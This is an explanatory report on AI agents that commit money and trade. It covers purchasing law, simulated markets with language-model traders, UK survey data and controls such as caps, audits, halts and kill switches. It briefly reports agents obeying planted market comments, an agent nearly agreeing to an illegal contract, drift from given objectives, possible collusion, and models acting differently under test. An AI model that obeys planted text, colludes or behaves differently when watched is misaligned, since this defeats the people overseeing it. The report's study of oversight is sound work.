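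### What a purchasing agent may commit to

An AI agent that buys supplies for a firm can make the same kind of commitment with a single message. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if nobody has reviewed the terms. Courts may also hold firms to prices far from the market price. In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled that a cryptocurrency platform had no right to reverse trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. A firm that wants its people to approve purchases therefore has to build that step into its own systems.

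There are few documented cases of agents that commit real money, and most of the accounts were written by companies involved in the work. In 2021, Walmart Canada tested a chatbot, made by the software firm Pactum, that negotiated with 89 suppliers of goods such as shop equipment. It reached agreement with 64 per cent of them and saved an average of 1.5 per cent, according to a 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review* co-written by Walmart staff. Buyers had decided beforehand which terms the chatbot could offer, and most of the suppliers were too small to justify a person's time.

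In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent chose products, found wholesalers and set prices. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts when customers asked. The shop started with about $1,000 and lost roughly a fifth of it within weeks. Its small budget limited the losses more than the agent's judgement did. A newer version made money more often, but it nearly agreed to buy onions months later at a fixed price before an employee pointed out that US law has banned such deals since 1958.

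Since 2025, firms that sell purchasing software have advertised agents that find suppliers, negotiate and order by themselves. Visa, Mastercard and Google have announced payment systems in which a customer sets an agent's spending limit beforehand. These announcements show that such controls exist, but not how many firms use them, how high the limits are, or how often people still approve each purchase.

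A limit on each order is the most obvious control, but it is not enough by itself, as Citigroup found with its basket of shares. An agent that can place orders of up to $500 without approval, and places 400 a day, can spend $200,000 before anyone checks the next morning. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop it after ten $500 orders. The firm can base this limit on how much it could afford to lose between reviews.

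Money spent today is also a poor measure of a commitment. A $400 monthly subscription passes a $500 limit, but a three-year contract for it costs $14,400. An agent's limit should therefore apply to the full amount the firm could owe under the contract.

A notice period can reduce that amount. If a firm can leave a $10,000-a-month contract with 90 days' notice, a bad decision costs about $30,000 from the day somebody spots it. Without that right, a new three-year contract costs $360,000. Notice periods can also work against the buyer, because many contracts renew for another year unless the customer cancels at least 90 days before they end. A review held a week after that deadline is too late to avoid paying for the extra year.

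People first negotiate a framework contract, which sets prices, quality and a maximum quantity for perhaps two years, and an agent then places individual orders on those terms. The agent cannot accept a bad price or an unknown supplier, but it can still order too much, up to the maximum. UK public purchasing works in a similar way. Under rules in force since February 2025, a public body must usually wait eight working days between announcing the winner of a large contract and signing it, but it does not have to wait when it places an order under an existing framework.

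Under this arrangement, a buyer who has fixed a price for two years pays too much if the market falls. California's utilities would have faced the same risk if they had bought power in advance. An agent that can compare prices every hour will often find a cheaper offer outside the framework. The people who signed the framework should decide whether the agent may accept that offer, because they know what the firm would lose if the cheaper supplier did not deliver.

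## Simulated markets with AI traders

Few public records show how AI agents behave when they trade, so researchers have studied them in artificial markets. Most of these experiments test whether the agents would start or worsen a panic. Only a few vary how quickly the agents respond.

### A run on an investment fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper of 2026, had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Fifty investors own one share each. Twenty of them always stay, and the other thirty can either redeem their share now for 1 or wait for the fund's investments to mature. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because a quick sale brings a poor price. If W investors redeem, everyone who stays receives

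2θ × (50 - 1.25W) / (50 - W)

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments. At a θ of 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others redeem, and less if more do. Her best choice therefore depends on what she expects of the others. Below 0.5 she should always redeem, and above 0.77 she should always stay. Between those values, it makes sense to stay if everyone stays and to redeem if everyone redeems, although all of them earn more by staying.

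The first type of investor was a trial-and-error Q-learning program, trained over half a million rounds. Thirty of these programs coordinated almost perfectly, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

The researchers then added default risk. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. An investor who cares only about the average should behave as before, but the programs now kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85. At that level, they redeemed for 1, although they would have earned 1.70 on average if they had all stayed.

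The researchers explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Each program keeps an estimate of what staying is worth and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the estimate is 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The program then redeems, so it no longer gets the good results that would correct its estimate. It still tries staying at random, but less and less often as training continues.

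Smaller losses weakened the effect. When investors recovered 0.75 after a default, with the average return unchanged, the programs stopped redeeming at a value of θ about 0.2 lower. Slower learning only postponed the drift towards redemption.

The second type of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. Thirty copies received the same instructions, and each decided once. Default risk made almost no difference to their decisions, because they compared average payoffs. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, some copies redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, they calculated the payoffs correctly but made different assumptions about one another. At a θ of 0.55, copies stayed if they expected the others to choose the best joint outcome, and redeemed if they expected caution, assumed even odds or prepared for the worst.

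The disagreement disappeared when each copy received a slightly different private estimate of θ. All thirty then assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and total redemptions closely followed the theoretical prediction.

In this game, the type of AI matters as much as the state of the fund. Anand and colleagues recommend trading halts that work whatever AI investors use, but the game has no clock and does not test a halt. A pause alone would not change what a Q-learning program has already learned. Even a guarantee like Roosevelt's in 1933 might not stop withdrawals at once, because a program that learns only from its own results would have to stay in the fund and get paid before it learned to stay. A firm could avoid this problem by testing its program on simple cases before using it. The language-model results come from one model, which newer DeepSeek models have since replaced.

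### Agents that are calmer than people

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic experiment in which people tend to produce price bubbles. The traded asset is always worth 14, because each period it pays an average dividend of 0.7 while cash earns 5 per cent, and the organisers buy it back for 14 after 30 periods. The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six language models. Each language-model market had 20 copies of the same model. The table shows how far the market price typically was from 14, measured as the root mean squared error.

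| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| All six models together | 2.4 |
| People (average price) | 20.7 |

Every model stayed much closer to the true value than people did. But Grok-2's markets still had a bubble and a crash, as did one of the three markets that mixed the models. Stronger models have since replaced all six.

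The experiment may make the models look more capable than they are. The right price can be calculated with one division, and economists have published similar experiments since the 1980s, so the models' training data may have included the problem. A real share has no agreed value that a trader can look up or calculate so easily.

Language models also copied one another less than people did in an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), summarised in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). The experiment repeated an earlier one in which finance professionals had to weigh a private clue against what others had done. The models followed their own clue 61 to 97 per cent of the time, while the professionals did so 46 to 51 per cent of the time. Cascades, in which traders ignore their own clues and follow the crowd, accounted for at most 9 per cent of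 the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'.

In a third comparison, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested feedback directly by having six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price 50 times in a row. In one market, high forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy shares they expect to go up. In the other, high forecasts lower it, as when farmers expect a good price and plant too much. The price settles at 60 in both. If the average forecast is 70, the next price is about 69.5 in the first market and 50.5 in the second.

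Like people, the models found the right price quickly in the second market and slowly in the first, where a wrong forecast nearly comes true and traders have little reason to change it. The models did this only with certain settings, including a memory of at least three rounds. Their forecasting strategies also varied less than people's, which helps when the common strategy is sound but leaves fewer traders to take the other side when it is wrong.

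### When agents make the same mistake

If traders' errors are independent, they largely cancel out in a big market. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how far this holds for language models. If s² is the variance of one agent's error, r the average correlation between agents' errors and N the number of agents, then

variance of the average error = (1 - r)s²/N + rs²

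The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. Across seven models and 64 trading scenarios, the variance was 0.021 with one model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added. More capable models deviated in more similar ways, and having the same developer made no clear difference. The link with capability is based on 21 pairs from only seven models, so one unusual model could affect it substantially.

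Ross and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of trading in a share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash as traders, one model at a time. The price stayed closer to the true value as more of these AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

In a second experiment, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. This time, prices were less accurate with more AI traders. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

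The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience, which is itself a realistic danger. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated market of GPT-4o agents with different instructions, such as to buy undervalued shares or to follow price trends. The agents kept to their instructions even when they lost money. Depending on the mix of agents, the market could produce bubbles or respond too weakly to news. The risk of herding therefore depends on how many firms write similar instructions, as well as on how many use the same model.

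### Changing the agents' speed

None of these experiments tests the effects of differences in speed. Lopez-Lira ran his market in rounds because language models respond too slowly for continuous trading, and he shuffled the orders within each round so that no agent gained from being early. Every agent acts once before the next round begins, so none can fall behind.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) did vary decision speed. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what they would do with 300 shares in 108 market situations. They turned the answers into probabilities that hundreds of simple agents followed in a simulated hour of trading with one-second steps. Each agent normally decided once every 240 seconds, roughly as long as TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system, takes to make a decision.

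The researchers then had an outside seller sell a large number of shares. The table shows how far the share price fell below the true value of $100 with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's answers.

| Time between an agent's decisions | 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes | 220,000 shares sold over five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 240 seconds | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 13.6% | 24.6% |
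| 60 seconds | 24.2% | 35.9% |

Most of this pattern comes from how the market's buyers respond to price. However fast the agents sell, the buyers buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, so the price falls until they buy as fast as others sell. In the larger sale, the outside seller sells about 733 shares a second, which pushes the price about $9 below $100. If the 400 agents sell their 120,000 shares within 240 seconds, they add 500 shares a second and the gap widens to about $15. If they sell within 60 seconds, they add 2,000 shares a second and the gap widens to about $34.

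Speed did harm here because DeepSeek's model, once it had made a loss, tended to sell after prices fell. Gemini's model sometimes bought, and 400 agents based on it deepened the larger fall only to 10.8 per cent. Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so its agents left that fall at 9.2 per cent.

Giving each DeepSeek agent its own interval, between 60 and 600 seconds, reduced the larger fall from 17.3 to 13.3 per cent. Some of this improvement may come from slower decisions, since the average interval rose to 330 seconds.

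Wang and Saxena also tested several safeguards against the larger sale:

| Safeguard | Deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|
| None | 17.3% |
| Five-minute exchange pause, modelled on the US rule for single shares | 12.9% |
| Automatic ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sharp drop | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops an agent from trading | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never triggered after another shock, an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation. The agents' selling lowered the price by 8.2 per cent over about four minutes, and the five-minute average behind the price band fell along with it. The automatic freeze, which responded to a sharp drop within one minute, prevented most of this fall. It also caused false alarms, an average of 0.6 per calm hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with Gemini agents.

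The design of the loss limit mattered even more. When the limit sold an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss instead of stopping the agent, 400 of 450 shocks turned into a fall of more than half. Each sale pushed other agents past their limits, as in the crypto liquidations of October 2025.

The ranking of these results is more credible than their size. The simulated market is thin, and its agents sell all their shares in one order. When they split each sale into four, the larger fall was 11.2 per cent. On the other hand, the buyers in the model never leave, whereas many market makers left in May 2010. The agents don't know about the exchange pause, so the simulation cannot produce a magnet effect. It also doesn't vary how long a human supervisor takes to act. Since the larger sale lasts five minutes, a supervisor who took that long would probably act when prices were near their lowest.

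*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares automated investment advisers that check every client's portfolio daily with advisers that review each client once every 21 trading days. In the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, the advisers' own trading lowered share prices 1.47 to 1.90 times as much with daily checks.

The slower reviews were staggered, much like the wage contracts in Taylor's model, so only about one client in 21 was reviewed on any given day. But the slower advisers also ignored small changes in a portfolio and did not trade more when clients were paying attention to the market. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the review interval. Kohli's agents are also equations, not language models.

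Most of the harm in this model came from automatic rules that sell when prices become volatile or a client's losses grow. Giving clients different rule settings, spreading trades over several days and restricting the agents' combined trading reduced the effect by 63 per cent. Using more AI providers made almost no difference, because differing opinions mostly moved money between shares rather than causing everyone to sell at once.

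### Project Logos

Central banks have begun to build their own simulation. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, will compare how language models and fixed rules do the job of an asset manager, who divides money among investments. The researchers want to see how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. A poster for the project adds that they will look for amplification under stress and test interventions.

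On 4 June 2026, the BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results. The project's stated aims do not mention reaction speed or the delay of a human supervisor. A simulation of this kind could test both by letting some managers decide more often than others and by delaying a supervisor's stop order by a set number of steps.

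## Surveys and official assessments: how much AI agents may do unsupervised

The simulated traders bought and sold without human approval. British financial firms rarely give AI agents that much freedom, judging by their answers to *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Officials still expect agents to gain more authority quickly, and are discussing how to stop them when something goes wrong.

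### What British firms report

The two authorities published the survey on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms replied, of which 86 per cent used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, and the figures on agents come from their answers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the shares for four levels of freedom. The last column assumes that all 105 firms answered the question.

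| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one firm can have several kinds of agent. (Legal 500 gives 80 per cent as the share of firms with any agents at all. The two readings differ little if nearly every firm with agents uses some of them for decision support.)

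Almost half the firms therefore have agents that take actions, but mostly ones that do not involve money. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that firms are willing to use agents for coding, internal productivity and customer messages. Fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned agents.

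Coding agents can still affect trading indirectly. One that installs software could repeat the faulty installation at Knight Capital without ever placing an order.

### How far to trust the answers

Firms chose whether to take part and described their own systems, so their answers are good evidence that a practice exists but weaker evidence of how common it is. If none of the 91 firms that skipped the full survey had agents, about 43 per cent of all 196 would have them, instead of 80 per cent. Legal 500 warns against reading too much into the rise in AI use from 75 per cent in 2024, because the respondents and the questions changed.

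The 2 per cent with broad autonomy is about two of the 105 firms. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Firms may also draw the line between "conditional" and "broad" autonomy differently, and a manager who knows that her supervisor will read the answer has a reason to choose the more cautious word.

A small share of firms can also account for a large share of activity. The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43 per cent of all reported systems and 62 per cent of those that mattered most to the business. A few accounts can do much of a market's trading, as in S&P 500 futures in May 2010, so two firms could matter a lot or very little, depending on which firms they are.

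Surveys elsewhere give very different figures. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 per cent of those, or about 58 per cent of all the firms, gave them autonomy. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that 13 per cent of institutions in Hong Kong used agents in the first seven months of 2026 and another 56 per cent planned to. Real differences between countries are unlikely to explain a range this wide. The Alliance's respondents may have counted an agent as autonomous if it did a task such as sorting invoices without supervision.

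The surveys agree more on what firms use AI for. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that four of the five most common uses were in the back office. The mismatch between fast decisions and slow oversight therefore still comes mostly from older software. The trading programs that react in microseconds follow rules that people wrote, and most would not count as AI agents in any of these surveys.

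### What officials expect

Sarah Breeden, then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. She concluded that authorities have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models competently.

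Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke of a "new age of delegation" in a speech published on 11 November but argued, according to Legal 500, that the underlying problem is old. Anyone who delegates a task risks the delegate pursuing a different goal, as when a broker on commission trades more than the client needs. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall also warned of collusion between trading agents and of a threat to the supply of liquidity.

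Comparing AI agents with human delegates is useful up to a point. A firm can threaten to dismiss a reckless trader or withhold her bonus, but such threats don't deter a program. Incentives have to target the people who deploy it, and they may learn what it did only after the loss.

The Financial Policy Committee published an assessment on 26 November. According to Business Quarter's summary, the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. The committee warns, however, that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent does what its owner wants.

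For example, a bank might have a million customers with £10,000 each when a competitor offers half a percentage point more interest. Few customers would bother to move their savings for an extra £50 a year. But if a fifth of customers had agents that moved savings to the best rate every day, £2 billion, or 20 per cent of the bank's deposits, would leave in a day. That is close to the pace of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, even though nobody doubts that this bank is sound.

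Customers' reluctance to fill in forms has incidentally protected banks from losing deposits. Deposit insurance does not replace this protection, because it removes the fear of loss but not the appeal of a better rate elsewhere. The bank in the example could win the money back by matching its competitor's rate, but on £10 billion of deposits this would cost £50 million a year. It also has to find £2 billion in the meantime.

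Some institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts. These restrictions preserve the buffer but also keep customers on poor rates, so banks have a commercial reason to call them a safety measure.

The committee's November report was mainly about other dangers, such as war in the Middle East, high share prices and the debts of companies that build data centres (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). It also connected agents with greater cyber and operational risks, according to Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından yapay zeka uyarısı! Küresel risk artıyor* (2026). Breeden, too, had called cyber attacks her most immediate concern. Officials want to prepare for the risk from agents that trade or move deposits, but none of these accounts describes such agents causing a crisis.

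### Five ways to control an agent

Breeden raised several of the controls in the table as questions to investigate. She did not present any of them as a decision.

| Control | Who decides | Speed | What could trigger it wrongly | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | An employee, each time | Minutes to hours, depending on the queue | A reviewer misunderstands a sound action | Experiments and the Citigroup case, mostly unfavourable |
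| Limits set beforehand, with a later audit | The firm's managers; software enforces the limit | Immediate for the limit, days or weeks for the audit | An unusual but genuine payment | Case reports, mostly favourable |
| Automatic halt | An exchange or regulator, beforehand | Milliseconds to seconds | Real news that justifies the new price | Large statistical studies with mixed results |
| Market-wide kill switch | Not settled | Seconds if automatic, minutes or more if officials decide | Real news, a false alarm or a cyber attack | Simulations only |
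| Public aims in agents' objectives | Firms, perhaps under a regulator's rules | No delay | A wrong estimate of market stress | No direct test |

### Approving every action

Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve everything that agents do. A bank whose agent makes 20,000 payments a day would need about 48 people working seven hours each to spend one minute on each payment. Automation bias would remain a problem even then, because reviewers would see thousands of correct payments for every wrong one.

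Approval is more useful when it is limited to a few large or irreversible actions. If only 50 of the 20,000 payments exceed £100,000, one person can spend eight minutes on each. She can telephone the recipient or look up the contract, which she couldn't do in a minute. The firm still needs another control for the 19,950 payments she never sees, and must prevent the agent from splitting a large payment into small ones.

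### Limits first, audit later

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, proposes building limits on AI agents into the payment system. Firms would have to register the wallets (accounts for digital money) that agents control. Regulators could cap the value or number of an agent's payments, restrict what it may pay for, and require a person to review unusual activity. They could also prepare a way to cut agents off in an emergency. If agents prove less dangerous than feared, regulators could relax these restrictions.

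A cap can also block a genuine, urgent payment. Suppose a fund's agent may pay out £5 million a day, and a sharp fall in prices obliges the fund to deposit £8 million of margin by noon. The cap would make the fund miss the payment on a day when other firms are already nervous. Somebody with the authority to raise the limit therefore has to be on duty, and waiting for their approval brings back part of the human delay.

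The audit has a different weakness. If a share p of an agent's actions is faulty and an auditor checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 - (1 - p)^n

If one action in 200 is faulty, an auditor needs to sample about 600 actions for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault. If one in 1,000 is faulty, she needs about 3,000. Audits are therefore good at finding frequent small errors but likely to miss rare large ones, for which the firm depends on the cap.

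Lewis Silkin reports that reviews and approvals before deployment were common in the UK survey, but monitoring and periodic review afterwards were much less common. These later checks matter most for systems bought from a supplier, because the supplier may change the model after the firm has approved it. About 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding of systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for systems from outside.

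Caps on single firms also do not control how much all firms sell together. If 500 firms each let an agent sell £10 million of shares a day, the agents can sell £5 billion a day without any firm exceeding its limit. The Knight and Citigroup cases are good evidence that a well-placed cap stops one firm's mistake, but not that caps stop many firms from selling for the same reason.

### Automatic halts

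A trading halt addresses that total because it applies to everyone in a market. Studies of trading pauses in New York and Tokyo reach different conclusions about whether prices are calmer afterwards, and they mostly cover trading by people and conventional programs. Agents that can read the rules may anticipate a halt more consistently than people do, which could strengthen the magnet effect.

Bank deposits don't trade on an exchange, so there is no trading to halt. A bank or regulator could instead delay transfers that agents request. But if the delay begins only once a bank has lost 5 per cent of its deposits, an agent instructed to keep money accessible has a reason to move it at 4 per cent. Depositors in other states similarly withdrew their money early after Michigan closed its banks in 1933. A permanent one-day delay on every such transfer would avoid this problem because there would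 be no threshold. Customers would have to wait a day even in ordinary times, but savings accounts with notice periods already work like this.

### A kill switch for the whole market

Breeden wants research into guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models cause a collapse. On 30 September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further and called for an AI kill switch before any regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

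The term can mean stopping all trading, as existing market-wide halts do, or stopping only AI agents while everyone else continues. Stopping only AI agents could remove buyers just when a market needs them, even though it sounds more precise.

Suppose buy orders for 1,000 shares are waiting at each penny below the current price, and agents placed the orders for 600 of those shares. Sellers want to sell 10,000 shares at once, and 4,000 of these come from agents. If everyone trades, the price falls by 10 pence. If officials switch off the agents, 6,000 shares remain for sale, but there are buy orders for only 400 shares at each penny, so the price falls by 15 pence. If agents had been selling 8,000 of the 10,000 shares, switching them off would have limited the fall to 5 pence.

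In this simple case, the switch helps only if agents make up a larger share of the selling than of the buying. Officials would have to know both shares within seconds, as they change. They would also have to know which orders come from agents, and this is one argument for registration.

In May 2010, pauses at individual share-trading firms did remove buyers in this way. Wang and Saxena's simulation supports a freeze more, but its ordinary buyers never leave, so it cannot show what happens when a freeze removes an important group of buyers.

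Stopping an agent may also leave its work half done. An agent stopped after buying shares but before selling futures against them would leave its owner exposed to a fall in the share price. A kill switch needs a rule for such positions and for payments already in transit. The crypto liquidations of October 2025 suggest that selling everything automatically would be the worst choice.

It is also unclear who would order a halt. Bank Underground suggests that a central bank could hold emergency controls where financial stability is at risk. But one country's central bank cannot stop trading abroad, and no authority could halt all the platforms where sterling fell in 2016. Milliken and Seers report that Bailey wants more international co-operation, particularly with China, on testing AI models before and after their release. Agreeing on when to stop them would be harder, because a halt has drawbacks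 for whoever orders it.

Companies that supply the models could cut agents off across borders. In the UK survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 54 per cent of the supplier relationships that firms reported. A cutoff by one of them could therefore stop many agents at once, but it could also interrupt fraud checks or customer service that may rely on the same model. An ordinary outage at a supplier could have the same effect.

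### Public aims in private agents

Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include aims of public policy. An agent might, for example, choose the action with the highest value of

expected gain to its owner - w × expected harm to the market

where w is the weight that it gives to the public. Suppose an immediate sale would save a fund £1 million but lower the value of other investors' holdings by £3 million. The agent sells if w is below one third and waits if w is higher.

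Such an objective would work without delay and restrain agents before a crisis began. But the agent can only guess at the £3 million, and a wrong guess could stop a pension fund from selling shares to pay its pensioners. Asset managers also have a duty to their clients, who might object to losing £1 million for the benefit of strangers. A voluntary scheme would probably fail, because a firm that sets w at zero still gains from other firms' restraint.

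Checking compliance would also be difficult. Lopez-Lira's simulated traders followed their instructions even when they lost money, which suggests that a written public aim would influence a language model. But Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so a regulator could not rely on a test alone. A shared aim could also make agents act alike, and a common rule against selling after a 5 per cent fall could create its own magnet effect. Project Logos could test such effects before anyone writes a rule.

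### The case for the existing rules

Many UK officials think the existing rules are enough for now. Hall did not ask for new ones. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October that his priority was to make full use of the FCA's existing powers. The FCA's guidance of 19 October creates no new expectations, though Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the FCA will ask more of firms as their models gain autonomy. On 30 October, the FCA and three other regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

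The strength of this position is that a rule about results does not depend on the technology. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block oversized orders whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent produced them. The EU's RTS 6 likewise applies to any trading algorithm. The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can interrupt them, but its list of high-risk uses in finance includes only credit scoring and life and health insurance, not trading.

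The Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on sound practices for AI on 10 June 2026. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that the Board described agents as a distinct challenge to human oversight. Business Quarter reports that there are 12 practices, covering areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The Board cannot impose them, so their effect depends on national regulators.

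In January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden rejected that description of the Bank in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). By June, however, she was saying that the existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that better ones might be needed.

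The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because they are concerned with different failures. Rules that hold a firm responsible for its agent suit a case like Knight's, where one firm's software malfunctioned, but they work poorly in the deposit example, where every agent follows its owner's instructions and no firm has done anything wrong.

Even that case may call for changes to the figures in existing rules more than for new laws. International liquidity rules already require banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, and banks must typically assume that 5 per cent of stable, insured household deposits will leave in that time. For the bank with £10 billion of deposits, that is £500 million in a month, but the agents moved £2 billion in a day. Regulators could raise the assumed outflow without mentioning AI, although banks would then have less money to lend.

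To choose such numbers, regulators need to know how often agents make errors and how often safeguards stop those errors. The FCA has said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses would cover some of the errors that crash investigations leave out.

The FCA also plans to speed up its own oversight. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that will monitor about 9,000 small firms in wholesale markets and help the FCA find market abuse in a billion rows of data a day. The agent could help the FCA notice problems sooner, but the time it takes to act on them may shrink much less, since the fines for Citigroup's fourteen-minute mistake took two years.
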